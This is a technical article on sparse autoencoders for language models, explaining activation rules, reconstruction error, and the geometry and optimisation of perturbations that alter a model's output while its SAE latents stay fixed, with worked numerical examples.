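# Perturbations that change a model's output while its sparse autoencoder latents stay fixed

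## What a sparse autoencoder records and what it leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It turns each state into a short list of active units, called latents, many of which have human-readable labels. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found latents in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to, for example, the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Researchers use these lists to explain a model's answers, and edit them to change the answers. Both uses assume that the list captures everything in the internal state that matters for the output. Researchers can test this assumption by altering the state while keeping the list fixed, then checking whether the output changes.

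### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Each layer computes the activation by reading a running vector, called the residual stream, and adding its own result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the residual stream as a direct path from the network's input to its output, which every block reads and writes. In Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, the stream is 3,584 numbers wide and runs through 42 layers, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026).

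Individual neurons in such networks often respond to unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. The overlap causes interference, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* as a readout effect, where reading along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features present on the same input. If few features are present at once, the interference stays rare and small.

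How far this applies to real language models is still disputed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as SAE latents do. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that superposition did not cause the mixed neurons in the early test cases, an argument the blogger thezvi discussed in *I Can See Everything* (October 2026). The dispute affects whether anyone needs SAEs much more than it affects the completeness test, which is used on an already trained SAE to find what its list omits.

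### From activation to code

Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ numbers, and let the SAE have $M$ latents, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Each latent $i$ has an encoder row $w_i$ (a vector as long as $x$) and a bias $b_i$. Together they give the latent's pre-activation:

$$\pi_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$$

An activation rule $\sigma$ then sets most of these values to zero. The result is the code, the full vector of latent values:

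$$z = \sigma(\pi(x))$$

The latents whose values are not zero form the active set. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code. It has one direction $d_i$ per latent and a bias of its own:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The vector $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Some SAEs subtract a bias vector from $x$ before encoding, which only changes the values of the $b_i$. Many papers call the $z_i$ "features". Shi and colleagues prefer "latents", since an SAE study still has to establish that these units match the features the model itself uses.

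A latent's encoder row and decoder direction do different jobs and need not point the same way. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the encoder as a detector and look to the decoder for the learned representation of a concept. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) initialize the two matrices as transposes of each other, but the matrices can diverge during training. Holding a latent fixed requires looking at the encoder row, because the decoder isn't used to compute the latent's value.

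Training usually minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, together with some penalty or limit on the number of active latents. This objective does not include the model's output, so it gives more weight to a direction along which activations vary a lot, even if later layers ignore it, than to a low-variance direction that affects the answer. Shi and colleagues describe a case study by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents in a cluster around one high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the output. An SAE that Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had two such latents. This example covers one direction in one model, so it does not show how common the mismatch is, only that the objective allows it. If the opposite mismatch occurs, and a low-variance direction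 has a large effect on the output, a perturbation along that direction could change the output without changing the latents.

### What counts as active

The rule $\sigma$ differs between SAE designs, and with it the meaning of "active".

Under ReLU, the oldest rule, a latent is active when its pre-activation is above zero, and its value equals that pre-activation. These SAEs usually train with a penalty on the sum of the latent values, which has the side effect of pushing all the values down.

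JumpReLU gives each latent its own positive threshold $\theta_i$. It outputs the full pre-activation if that exceeds the threshold and zero otherwise, so a latent's value jumps from zero to at least $\theta_i$ when it activates. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) motivates the design with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. ReLU lets the low positive values through as false positives. Lowering the bias would remove them, but it would also subtract the same amount from every genuine value. A separate threshold can remove them without reducing the genuine values.

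TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU in their code, but this makes no visible difference to training because the $k$ largest values are almost always positive. Under TopK, whether a latent is active depends on all the other latents. It can drop to zero while its own pre-activation stays the same, because another latent's pre-activation has risen above it.

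Suppose an SAE has three latents with pre-activations (2.0, 0.3, −0.5), and a perturbation raises only the third, to 0.4.

| Rule | Code before | Code after |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2.0, 0.3, 0) | (2.0, 0.3, 0.4) |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | (2.0, 0, 0) | (2.0, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 2 | (2.0, 0.3, 0) | (2.0, 0, 0.4) |

The same movement adds a latent under ReLU, swaps one latent for another under TopK and leaves no trace at all under JumpReLU.

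A fourth rule, BatchTopK, works differently during and after training. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) apply the limit to a whole batch of activations, so some activations can have more active latents than others. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how a fixed threshold, estimated from training statistics, replaces the ranking after training. In a perturbation experiment, such an SAE behaves like a JumpReLU SAE with a single shared threshold. If the batch rule were left on, the code of one activation could change because of other activations in the batch.

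Few latents are active at once under any of these rules. The standard Gemma-2-9B SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* has about 131,000 latents, of which 114 are active on average. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses SAEs with 16,384 latents, of which 10 to 20 are active. Templeton and colleagues report fewer than 300 active per token in SAEs with up to 34 million latents.

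### The reconstruction error

A list of 114 values will not normally reproduce a vector of 3,584 numbers exactly. The difference is the reconstruction error:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \hat{x} + e$$

The reconstructions of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in $e$. Some of this error comes from latent values that training has pushed too low and from weak signals below a threshold. Some presumably belongs to features for which the SAE has no latent. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in the model. The error can't be dismissed as noise, because when Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing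 power.

Researchers who edit latents therefore tend to keep the error. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into reconstruction and error, set one latent in the reconstruction to a chosen value ("clamping" it), leave the error alone and pass the sum on to the next layer. Jørgensen and Hansen do the same. With $z'$ for the edited code, the new activation is

$$x' = \hat{x}(z') + e$$

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) writes the edited activation as the old activation plus the change in the reconstruction, $x' = x + \hat{x}(z') - \hat{x}(z)$. This equals $\hat{x}(z') + e$, where $e = x - \hat{x}(z)$ is the reconstruction error. Multiplying latent $i$, with decoder direction $d_i$, by a factor $\alpha$ therefore adds only $(\alpha - 1) z_i d_i$ to the activation. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) describe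 keeping the error as standard practice.

The split also shows where a code-preserving perturbation goes. Suppose that adding a vector $\delta$ to $x$ leaves every latent value the same. The reconstruction depends only on the code, so it stays the same too, and

$$x + \delta = \hat{x} + (e + \delta)$$

When every latent stays fixed, so does the reconstruction, and all of $\delta$ goes into the error. If the model ran on the reconstruction alone at that point, the perturbation could not affect anything downstream. But if the experimenter fixes only a chosen group of latents, the others may change, and the reconstruction may change with them. The perturbation may then affect the output through labelled latents outside the group.

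### Measuring a change in the output

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Researchers compare the outputs before and after a perturbation in three main ways.

A logit difference is the score of one token minus the score of another. Cui and colleagues use it on indirect-object identification, a task in which the model chooses between two names. After "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", a model might score "Mary" 3 points above "John", which means odds of about 20 to 1. A perturbation that puts "Mary" 1 point below "John" lowers the logit difference by 4.

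The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens before and after the change. It is $\sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, where $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ is the altered one, and it is zero only when the two are identical. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). The divergence can reflect changes that a logit difference misses, such as a third token overtaking both names, but it does not show which tokens became more likely.

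The coarsest measure is whether the model's answer changes. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the output of a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. It answered 2, but when they clamped a latent for addition to five times its usual maximum, it answered 3. The latents did not stay fixed in this example, because the clamp changed one of them. In the two-name task, Cui and colleagues look for a change of sign in the logit difference.

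Flips are easy to count, but they can exaggerate how much a model's output changed. If two answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, swapping those probabilities flips the answer with a KL divergence of less than 0.001. If the leading answer's probability instead falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer doesn't flip, but the divergence is over 0.2. A flip rate is therefore more informative alongside the probabilities the model gave its original answers.

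### The search problem

The optimisation problem is to find the perturbation that changes the output most while leaving the latents unchanged and staying within a maximum length, called the norm budget. Without this budget, a search could overwrite the activation with something unrelated, which is why Cui and colleagues bound their perturbations. If the latents were allowed to change, the problem would be ordinary steering.

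The requirement that latents stay fixed can be more or less strict. A fixed-magnitude constraint requires the active latents to keep their exact values. A fixed-support constraint requires only that the same latents stay active. A selected-set constraint applies only to a chosen group of latents. Cui and colleagues study a selected set. They first clamp the chosen latents so that the model loses its original answer, then look for a small perturbation that restores the answer while those latents stay near their clamped values. They distinguish a causal handle, a set of latents whose editing changes the behaviour, from a complete bottleneck, a set that every way of producing the behaviour depends on. Ordinary editing experiments can show that a set is a causal handle, but a successful search is evidence against its being a complete bottleneck.

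The converse problem, in which the latents change but the output does not, is a separate question about how stable the SAE's description is.

One can perturb either the activation or the input. An activation-level perturbation adds $\delta$ to the vector inside the running model, at a chosen layer and token. It can point in any direction, including directions that no text would produce. An input-level perturbation changes the text, and the model computes the resulting activations. Jørgensen and Hansen compare harmless examples of the two. To get a poem about baseball, one can clamp a baseball latent or tell the model in the prompt to include baseball.

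Changing the input text guarantees that the new activation is one the model really computes, but it makes "the same code" harder to define, because the change can affect many tokens and layers at once. The codes can also match trivially. Information in these models flows only forwards through the text, so, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, the word "bar" has the same internal representation in "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". Its code is therefore identical in the two sentences even if the model continues them differently, and this match isn't evidence about the SAE. An input-level test has to compare codes at tokens that the change can affect.

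## Geometry: which perturbations leave the code unchanged

At a given activation, the SAE encoder's rows, biases and activation rule determine which perturbations leave the code unchanged. The model's later layers have no effect on this, so one can work out the full set of these perturbations before running the model on any of them.

### Equations and inequalities

Adding $\delta$ to $x$ shifts every pre-activation by a dot product:

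$$\pi_i(x + \delta) = \pi_i(x) + w_i \cdot \delta$$

Under ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK alike, the value of an active latent equals its pre-activation. The latent therefore keeps its exact value only if $\delta$ is orthogonal to its encoder row. If $A$ is the active set and contains $k$ latents, this gives $k$ linear equations:

$$w_i \cdot \delta = 0 \quad \text{for every } i \in A$$

An inactive latent has more freedom. Its value is zero anywhere below the cutoff, so its pre-activation can fall without limit and can rise by as much as its margin $m_j$:

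$$w_j \cdot \delta \le m_j \quad \text{for every } j \notin A$$

The margin is $-\pi_j$ under ReLU and $\theta_j - \pi_j$ under JumpReLU. Under TopK it is the smallest active pre-activation minus $\pi_j$, and the latent's pre-activation must stay strictly below the smallest active one to avoid a tie. Together, the $k$ equations and $M - k$ inequalities form the fixed-magnitude constraint for the whole code.

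A fixed-support constraint has no equations. Under ReLU or JumpReLU an active latent only has to stay above its own threshold, which is one more inequality, $w_i \cdot \delta > -m_i$, where $m_i$ is now the distance down to the threshold. Under TopK the cutoff moves when the active values move, so every active latent has to outrank every inactive one:

$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot \delta > -(\pi_i - \pi_j) \quad \text{for every } i \in A,\ j \notin A$$

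With 12,288 latents and $k = 128$, requiring every active pre-activation to exceed every inactive one gives about 1.56 million inequalities. A much shorter equivalent condition is that some number $t$ lies below all the active pre-activations and above all the inactive ones.

Every perturbation that satisfies the fixed-magnitude constraint also satisfies the fixed-support constraint, so a search under fixed support can do at least as well. But its successes are weaker evidence about what the SAE misses, because the output may have changed through the labelled latents if their active values moved.

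To keep only a selected set of latents fixed, Cui and colleagues require $w_i \cdot \delta = 0$ for each latent in the set. This is stricter than necessary for a selected latent that is off, which needs only an inequality. Under TopK, the condition can also be insufficient, because other latents can overtake a selected latent whose pre-activation hasn't changed. For example, a two-dimensional activation $(x_1, x_2)$ might feed three latents with pre-activations $x_2$, $x_1 + 2$ and $2 - x_1$, of which TopK keeps two. At $(-2, 1)$ the pre-activations are (1, 0, 4), so the first latent is active with a value of 1. The move to $(0, 1)$ is orthogonal to the first latent's encoder row and leaves its pre-activation at 1, but the pre-activations are now (1, 2, 2), so TopK drops it. At $(2, 1)$ they are (1, 4, 0), and the first latent is active again with a value of 1.

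### Why the freedom comes from thresholding

If an SAE output all $M$ pre-activations instead of the code, a perturbation would leave that output unchanged only if $w_i \cdot \delta = 0$ for every latent, active or not. Since there are many more encoder rows than dimensions, the rows normally span the whole space, and only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. The standard Gemma-2-9B SAE, for example, has about 131,000 rows in 3,584 dimensions. Any 3,584 linearly independent rows, with their pre-activations, would determine the activation exactly.

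The encoder's matrix multiplication normally loses no information, but the activation rule then replaces most of the pre-activations with zeros. For each zeroed latent, the code records only that the pre-activation was below the cutoff, so an equation becomes an inequality. The encoder null space for the fixed latents therefore grows from a single point to a space of $n - k$ dimensions or more.

The one exception is that training could produce an encoder whose rows are all orthogonal to some direction. Moving along that direction would change no pre-activation, so no margin would limit the movement. It seems more likely that every row has only a small component along some direction, so that even long steps along it would use up little of any margin. Low-variance directions are natural places to look, because encoding them does little to reduce the training loss.

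### Encoder rows and decoder directions

Since researchers usually steer with the decoder directions $d_i$, it is tempting to hold latents fixed by moving orthogonally to those instead. In classical sparse coding this would be correct. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, study an encoder with no rows of its own. It finds the code by minimising

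$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions, $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute code values and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the encoder favours sparse codes. At the minimum, the dot product of each active decoder direction with the reconstruction error is exactly $\lambda$ or $-\lambda$, and for each inactive direction it is at most $\lambda$ in size. If the code stays fixed while $x$ moves by $\delta$, the error also moves by $\delta$. The old code is then still optimal if $\delta$ is orthogonal to the active decoder directions and the inactive dot products stay within $\lambda$. These are again equations for the active latents and inequalities for the rest, with decoder directions in place of encoder rows.

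An SAE replaces the minimisation with a single multiplication by separately learned encoder rows, so the decoder no longer affects the code. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an extreme case, a latent whose decoder direction matches a feature but whose encoder row almost never produces an activation in the top $k$.

In practice, encoder and decoder vectors differ enough that a search restricted to steps orthogonal to the decoder directions could change the latents it is meant to hold fixed. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder and decoder vectors. The average was about 0.8 across the layers of Gemma-2-9B, fell to about 0.55 in the early layers, and was lower still in SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is $c$, a step of length 1 orthogonal to the decoder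 direction can shift the pre-activation by up to $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, which is 0.6 at a cosine of 0.8 and 0.84 at 0.55.

### How many directions remain

Each independent equation removes one dimension. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so if 60 latents are active and their encoder rows are independent, the equations leave 2,304 − 60 = 2,244 dimensions.

The output gradient $g$ points in the direction in which the output rises fastest. If that direction were random, an expected 2,244/2,304, or 97.4%, of the gradient's squared length would lie in the remaining space, so it would keep about 98.7% of its length, the square root of that share. With 114 active latents and a width of 3,584, as in the Gemma-2-9B SAE, it would keep about 98.4% of its length.

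Real gradients aren't random, however. If the output depended only on the values of the 60 active latents, its gradient would be a combination of their 60 encoder rows, and none of it would lie in the other 2,244 dimensions. The number of dimensions is the same whether the SAE captures everything relevant or nothing, so it can't measure completeness.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86 to 94% of the dimensions at a layer have no first-order effect on the model's output. At a width of 2,304, this would leave 138 to 323 dimensions that do. Fixing 60 latents can remove at most 60 of these, so at least 78 would remain. This suggests that a perturbation can almost always change the output in some way while the latents stay fixed, such as by slightly shifting the probabilities of unrelated tokens. It does not guarantee a change in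 one particular quantity, such as the score difference between two names, because the gradient of that quantity can easily lie in the span of the 60 rows.

### How margins limit a step

The equations determine which directions are open, and the margins determine how far one can go along each. Let $u$ be an open direction of length 1. A step of length $s$ raises the pre-activation of inactive latent $j$ by $s\,(w_j \cdot u)$. The longest step that preserves the code is therefore

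$$s_{\max}(u) = \min_{j \notin A,\; w_j \cdot u > 0} \frac{m_j}{w_j \cdot u}$$

If no inactive latent has a positive dot product with $u$, the step can be arbitrarily long. A cruder limit applies in every direction. A latent cannot switch on or off if the step is shorter than the latent's margin divided by the length of its encoder row, so a step shorter than the smallest of these ratios leaves the set of active latents unchanged.

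In high dimensions, the crude limit is much smaller than the step most directions allow. If encoder rows have length 1, the dot product between a row and a random unit vector in 2,304 dimensions is typically about 1/48. An inactive latent with a margin of 0.1 switches on after a step of 0.1 along its row, but only after a step of about 5 in a typical direction. An SAE has many inactive latents, though, and the largest dot product among 16,384 of them would be about four times the typical size. If all of them had margins of 0.1, the first would switch on after a step of about 1.2.

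TopK needs slightly different treatment because the cutoff can move. Li (2026) proves in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that the active set can't change if every pre-activation moves by less than half the gap between the $k$th and $(k+1)$th largest, and by less than the cutoff, so that the active latents stay positive. The bound is half the gap because the weakest active latent can fall while the strongest inactive one rises. Under a fixed-magnitude constraint the active latents don't move, so the inactive pre-activations can rise by any amount less than the full gap.

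This gap is often tiny. In five pairs of public TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, Li found that the median margin of the inactive latent nearest the cutoff was between 0.008 and 0.018, while the cutoff was 6 to 15% of the largest pre-activation.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that the crowding increases with $k$. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and counted how often the gap at the cutoff was below 0.01. The share rose from 10% of examples at $k = 32$ to 27% at $k = 64$ and 54% at $k = 128$, while dictionary width made little difference. Each example was an activation averaged over the tokens of a short text, so the figures may differ for the single-token activations that most perturbation experiments use.

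The same experiments show that a latent's margin, its distance from the cutoff, predicts whether it changes under natural disturbances. When Huang and colleagues paraphrased a text, the active latents nearest the cutoff turned off 94% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time. In a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 62% and 1.5%.

A small margin restricts a deliberate search much less than a random step, because the search can avoid changing the latents nearest the cutoff. Suppose $\delta$ must be orthogonal to the rows of the 500 inactive latents closest to the cutoff, as well as to the rows of the active latents. In the example with 2,304 dimensions, 1,744 would remain, and a random gradient projected onto them would still keep 87% of its length.

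Wide margins make a latent less likely to switch on or off by accident, but they also let the activation move further without changing the code. When Huang and colleagues widened the gap during training, the share of examples with a gap below 0.01 fell from 54% to 27%, but the squared reconstruction error roughly quadrupled, so the code captured less of the activation.

The effect of a step that goes slightly too far depends on the activation rule. A latent that has just switched on has a value near zero under ReLU, but jumps from zero to about the cutoff under JumpReLU or TopK. Li set one latent to zero in one layer and looked at the SAE in the next. In the TopK pairs, the active set changed in 74 to 89% of cases, and when it did, the latents that had switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in the code. In a ReLU pair, some latent crossed zero in 69% of cases, but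 such latents accounted for only about 5% of the change.

### The shape of the regions

The activations that share an active set form a region, and a fixed-support search takes place inside one such region. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) describes these regions for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. Each region is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, $Hx > c$. It is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Inside the region, the reconstruction is a fixed affine function of the activation (a linear function plus a constant). Fixing the magnitudes too restricts the search to a flat slice through the region, with $n - k$ dimensions if the $k$ active rows are independent.

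The region of activations that share an active set is convex, so if $\delta$ preserves the active set, every shorter step in the same direction does too. If the output is a linear function of the activation, the problem becomes a convex optimisation with a single best value, which a standard solver can find. The search is hard in a language model because the output is nonlinear.

For TopK, the regions form a known geometric object called a power diagram. An ordinary Voronoi diagram divides space according to which of several centres is nearest. A power diagram gives each centre $\mu_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$ and compares $\|x - \mu_i\|^2 - \alpha_i$ instead of the plain distance. Budd and colleagues take each encoder row as a centre, $\mu_i = w_i$, with weight $\alpha_i = 2b_i + \|w_i\|^2$. Expanding the square then gives

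$$\|x - w_i\|^2 - \alpha_i = \|x\|^2 - 2(w_i \cdot x + b_i) = \|x\|^2 - 2\pi_i(x)$$

The term $\|x\|^2$ is the same for every latent, so the $k$ largest pre-activations belong to the $k$ nearest centres in this weighted sense. Grouping points by their $k$ nearest centres gives a $k$th-order power diagram.

The $k$th-order power diagram of a TopK encoder is also an ordinary power diagram with one centre for every possible set of $k$ latents. The centre for a set $S$ is the mean of its encoder rows, and with a suitable weight its power distance equals the average power distance of the rows in $S$. The $k$ nearest rows have the lowest average of any set of that size, so the two diagrams coincide. Conversely, every $k$th-order power diagram corresponds to some TopK encoder, but some ordinary power diagrams with the right number of cells do not. Budd and colleagues give the corners of a regular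 hexagon as a counterexample, since no four points in the plane have those six corners as their pairwise means.

The diagram makes it easy to read off the distance to each wall. The plane where inactive latent $j$ overtakes active latent $i$ is at a distance of

$$\frac{\pi_i - \pi_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|}$$

from the activation. Two latents with similar encoder rows are therefore hard to swap unless their pre-activations are almost equal, because most movements raise or lower both together. With a gap of 0.1 and rows of length 1, the distance is about 0.07 if the rows are orthogonal and 0.22 if their cosine is 0.9.

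These cells are defined without regard to the signs of the pre-activations, but many TopK SAEs also apply a ReLU. Huang and colleagues report that at higher $k$ the $k$th largest pre-activation is frequently negative. The ReLU then sets some of the selected latents to zero, and the boundaries where pre-activations cross zero divide the cells into smaller pieces, which are still convex.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that under ReLU and JumpReLU, the set of activations on which one chosen latent is active is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Under TopK, it is a union of many cells. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a union can consist of several pieces and need not be convex. In the two-dimensional example above, the set is not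 convex because the first latent is active at both ends of a straight path but inactive in the middle. A selected-set search on a TopK SAE can therefore reach a valid end point along a path that breaks the constraint, so a method that stops at the first violation could miss that end point.

### Where the perturbation goes

If the code changes by $\Delta z$, the reconstruction changes by $D\,\Delta z$, and the error has to account for the rest of the movement:

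$$\Delta e = \delta - D\,\Delta z$$

With every latent fixed, $\Delta z = 0$ and $\Delta e = \delta$, so the output of a model run on the reconstruction alone can't change, however large $\delta$ is and however nonlinear the later layers are. Experimenters can check this by inserting the reconstruction at the perturbed layer and token. If the output still changes, either a latent has moved or the code has a bug.

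A perturbation $\delta$ that keeps the same latents active can still change their values, so it can change both the reconstruction and the error. With ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK, the active values change by $W_A \delta$, where $W_A$ is the matrix of active encoder rows. The reconstruction changes by $D_A W_A \delta$, where the columns of $D_A$ are the active decoder directions, and the error changes by the remainder, $\delta - D_A W_A \delta$.

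The error can also change by more than the activation does. In Li's TopK pairs, the latents that switched on or off produced a decoded change 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the change in the activation itself, at the median, and the error cancelled the excess. A large change in the error therefore isn't enough to show that the perturbation left the latents unchanged, which requires checking the code directly.

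The SAE may have a latent for the direction of $\delta$ even when $\delta$ goes into the error. The decoder directions normally span the whole space too, and $\delta$ can point along the direction of an inactive latent, as long as that latent stays below its cutoff.

### How far the output can move

Let $f$ be a single output number, such as a logit difference, and let $g$ be its gradient at $x$. For a small perturbation, the change in $f$ is approximately $g \cdot \delta$. The equations for the active latents mean that only part of $g$ matters. Define the projection

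$$P = I - W_A^\top (W_A W_A^\top)^{+} W_A$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which also handles dependent rows. $P$ removes from a vector everything that lies in the span of the active encoder rows. Cui and colleagues use the same kind of matrix for their selected latents. A perturbation that satisfies the equations has nothing to remove, so $P\delta = \delta$, and therefore

$$g \cdot \delta = g \cdot P\delta = (Pg) \cdot \delta \le \|Pg\|\,\|\delta\|$$

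With a norm budget $\varepsilon$, the first-order change in the output is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\|Pg\|$$

that is, the budget times the length of the projected output gradient. A step of length $\varepsilon$ along $Pg$ reaches this value for an increase, and a step along $-Pg$ reaches it for a decrease, provided that no inactive latent switches on first. If one does, the best allowed change is smaller. Under fixed support the equations disappear and the corresponding bound is $\varepsilon\,\|g\|$, with the margins of the active latents as an additional limit.

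The ratio $\|Pg\| / \|g\|$ therefore measures how much of the output's local sensitivity remains when a perturbation must leave the active latents unchanged. It is 0 if the gradient lies entirely in the span of the active encoder rows, and about 0.987 for a random gradient in the 2,304-dimensional example.

The bound also shows why random perturbations are a weak test. A random unit vector in a 2,244-dimensional space typically has a dot product with $Pg$ of about 1/47 of the length of $Pg$. Even if 100 random code-preserving perturbations barely change the output, one along $Pg$ may change it more than ten times as much as any of them.

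The approximation gets worse as the budget grows. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance, the error in the first-order estimate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} L \varepsilon^2$. A small $\|Pg\|$ is therefore good evidence that no code-preserving perturbation has much effect when the budget is small. It is weak evidence when the budget is large, because the gradient may gain a component along the open directions further along the path.

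### A worked example

In a three-dimensional example, the activation is $x = (2, 1, 0.2)$ and the JumpReLU SAE has four latents, no biases and a threshold of 0.5 for every latent. The perturbation adds 0.2 to the third coordinate.

| Latent | Encoder row | Pre-activation before | Pre-activation after | Value before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
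| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, −1, 1)/√3 | −1.62 | −1.50 | 0 |

The code is (2, 1, 0, 0) both times. The four encoder rows span all three dimensions, so no nonzero perturbation leaves every pre-activation the same. But only latents 1 and 2 are active, and their two equations leave the third coordinate free. It can rise by 0.3 before latent 3 reaches its threshold. Latent 4 would allow a rise of about 3.67, so latent 3 sets the limit.

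Let the output be the dot product of the activation with a readout vector $r = (0.5, 0, -3)$, and let its sign decide the answer. Before the perturbation, the output is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. After it, the output is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the answer flips while the code stays the same.

A smaller step is enough to flip the answer. With fixed magnitudes, raising the third coordinate by $t$ gives an output of $0.4 - 3t$, which reaches zero at $t = 0.133$ and changes sign just beyond it. With fixed support, the first two coordinates can move as well, and the shortest path to zero lies along the full gradient. Its length is $0.4/\|r\| = 0.4/3.04$, or 0.132, and the perturbation is about (−0.022, 0, 0.130). Latent 1 falls from 2 to 1.978, and both active latents stay active. This step is barely shorter because the readout depends mostly on the third coordinate, which was already free to move.

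If the decoder directions of latents 1 and 2 equal their encoder rows, the reconstruction is (2, 1, 0), and the error grows from (0, 0, 0.2) to (0, 0, 0.4). The readout gives 1.0 both before and after the perturbation when run on the reconstruction alone. The SAE has a latent for the direction that flipped the answer, since the perturbation points exactly along the encoder row of latent 3. In this example, the signal is missing from the code because it is below that latent's threshold, so adding another latent with the same direction and threshold would not help.

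If the readout is instead (3, 0, −0.5) and everything else stays the same, the output starts at 6 − 0.1 = 5.9. With fixed magnitudes, the largest allowed rise of 0.3 lowers it only to 5.75. The first-order bound alone would permit a flip at a budget of 11.8, since the projected gradient has length 0.5, but latent 3 switches on long before that. With fixed support, the first coordinate must stay above 0.5 and the third can't exceed 0.5, so the output stays above 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. No flip is possible under either constraint, however large the norm budget, even though the number of free directions and the margins are the same as before.

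The activation rule matters as much as the readout. Under plain ReLU, latent 3 would already be active at 0.2. With fixed magnitudes, the three active rows would rule out every perturbation except zero, so even the first readout could not flip. Under TopK with $k = 2$, the third coordinate could rise by almost 0.8 before latent 3 overtook latent 2. That is more than twice the increase that JumpReLU allows, but the output of the second readout would still be above 5.5.

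## Optimisation methods: penalties, projections and tolerances

Because a language model's output is nonlinear, researchers search for a perturbation in small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. In the two-name task, let $f(\delta)$ be the score of "John" minus the score of "Mary" after adding $\delta$ to the activation. Simply following the gradient of $f$ would raise $f$, but would usually change the latents too. Penalties, projections and re-encoding are different ways to keep the latents fixed.

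### Penalties

The penalty method subtracts a charge for latent drift from the objective. If $S$ is the set of latents to hold, the search maximises

$$f(\delta) - \lambda\,\|z_S(x+\delta) - z_S(x)\|^2$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets the price of drift. The search starts from $\delta = 0$, computes the gradient of the whole expression and takes a small step along it. If $\delta$ is now longer than the norm budget, the search scales it back to that length. After a fixed number of rounds, the experimenter encodes $x + \delta$ and checks the latents. This needs only ordinary automatic differentiation, and it works for latents at any number of layers.

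A squared penalty almost never holds a latent exactly, because its gradient is zero until the latent moves. If a latent's encoder row has length 1 and is orthogonal to the others, and moving the latent by one unit raises $f$ by $a$, then the search settles at a drift of $a/(2\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. For $a = 1$, a weight of 5 leaves a drift of 0.1. Reducing the drift to 0.001 takes a weight of 500, and plain gradient ascent is then unstable unless the step size is below 0.002.

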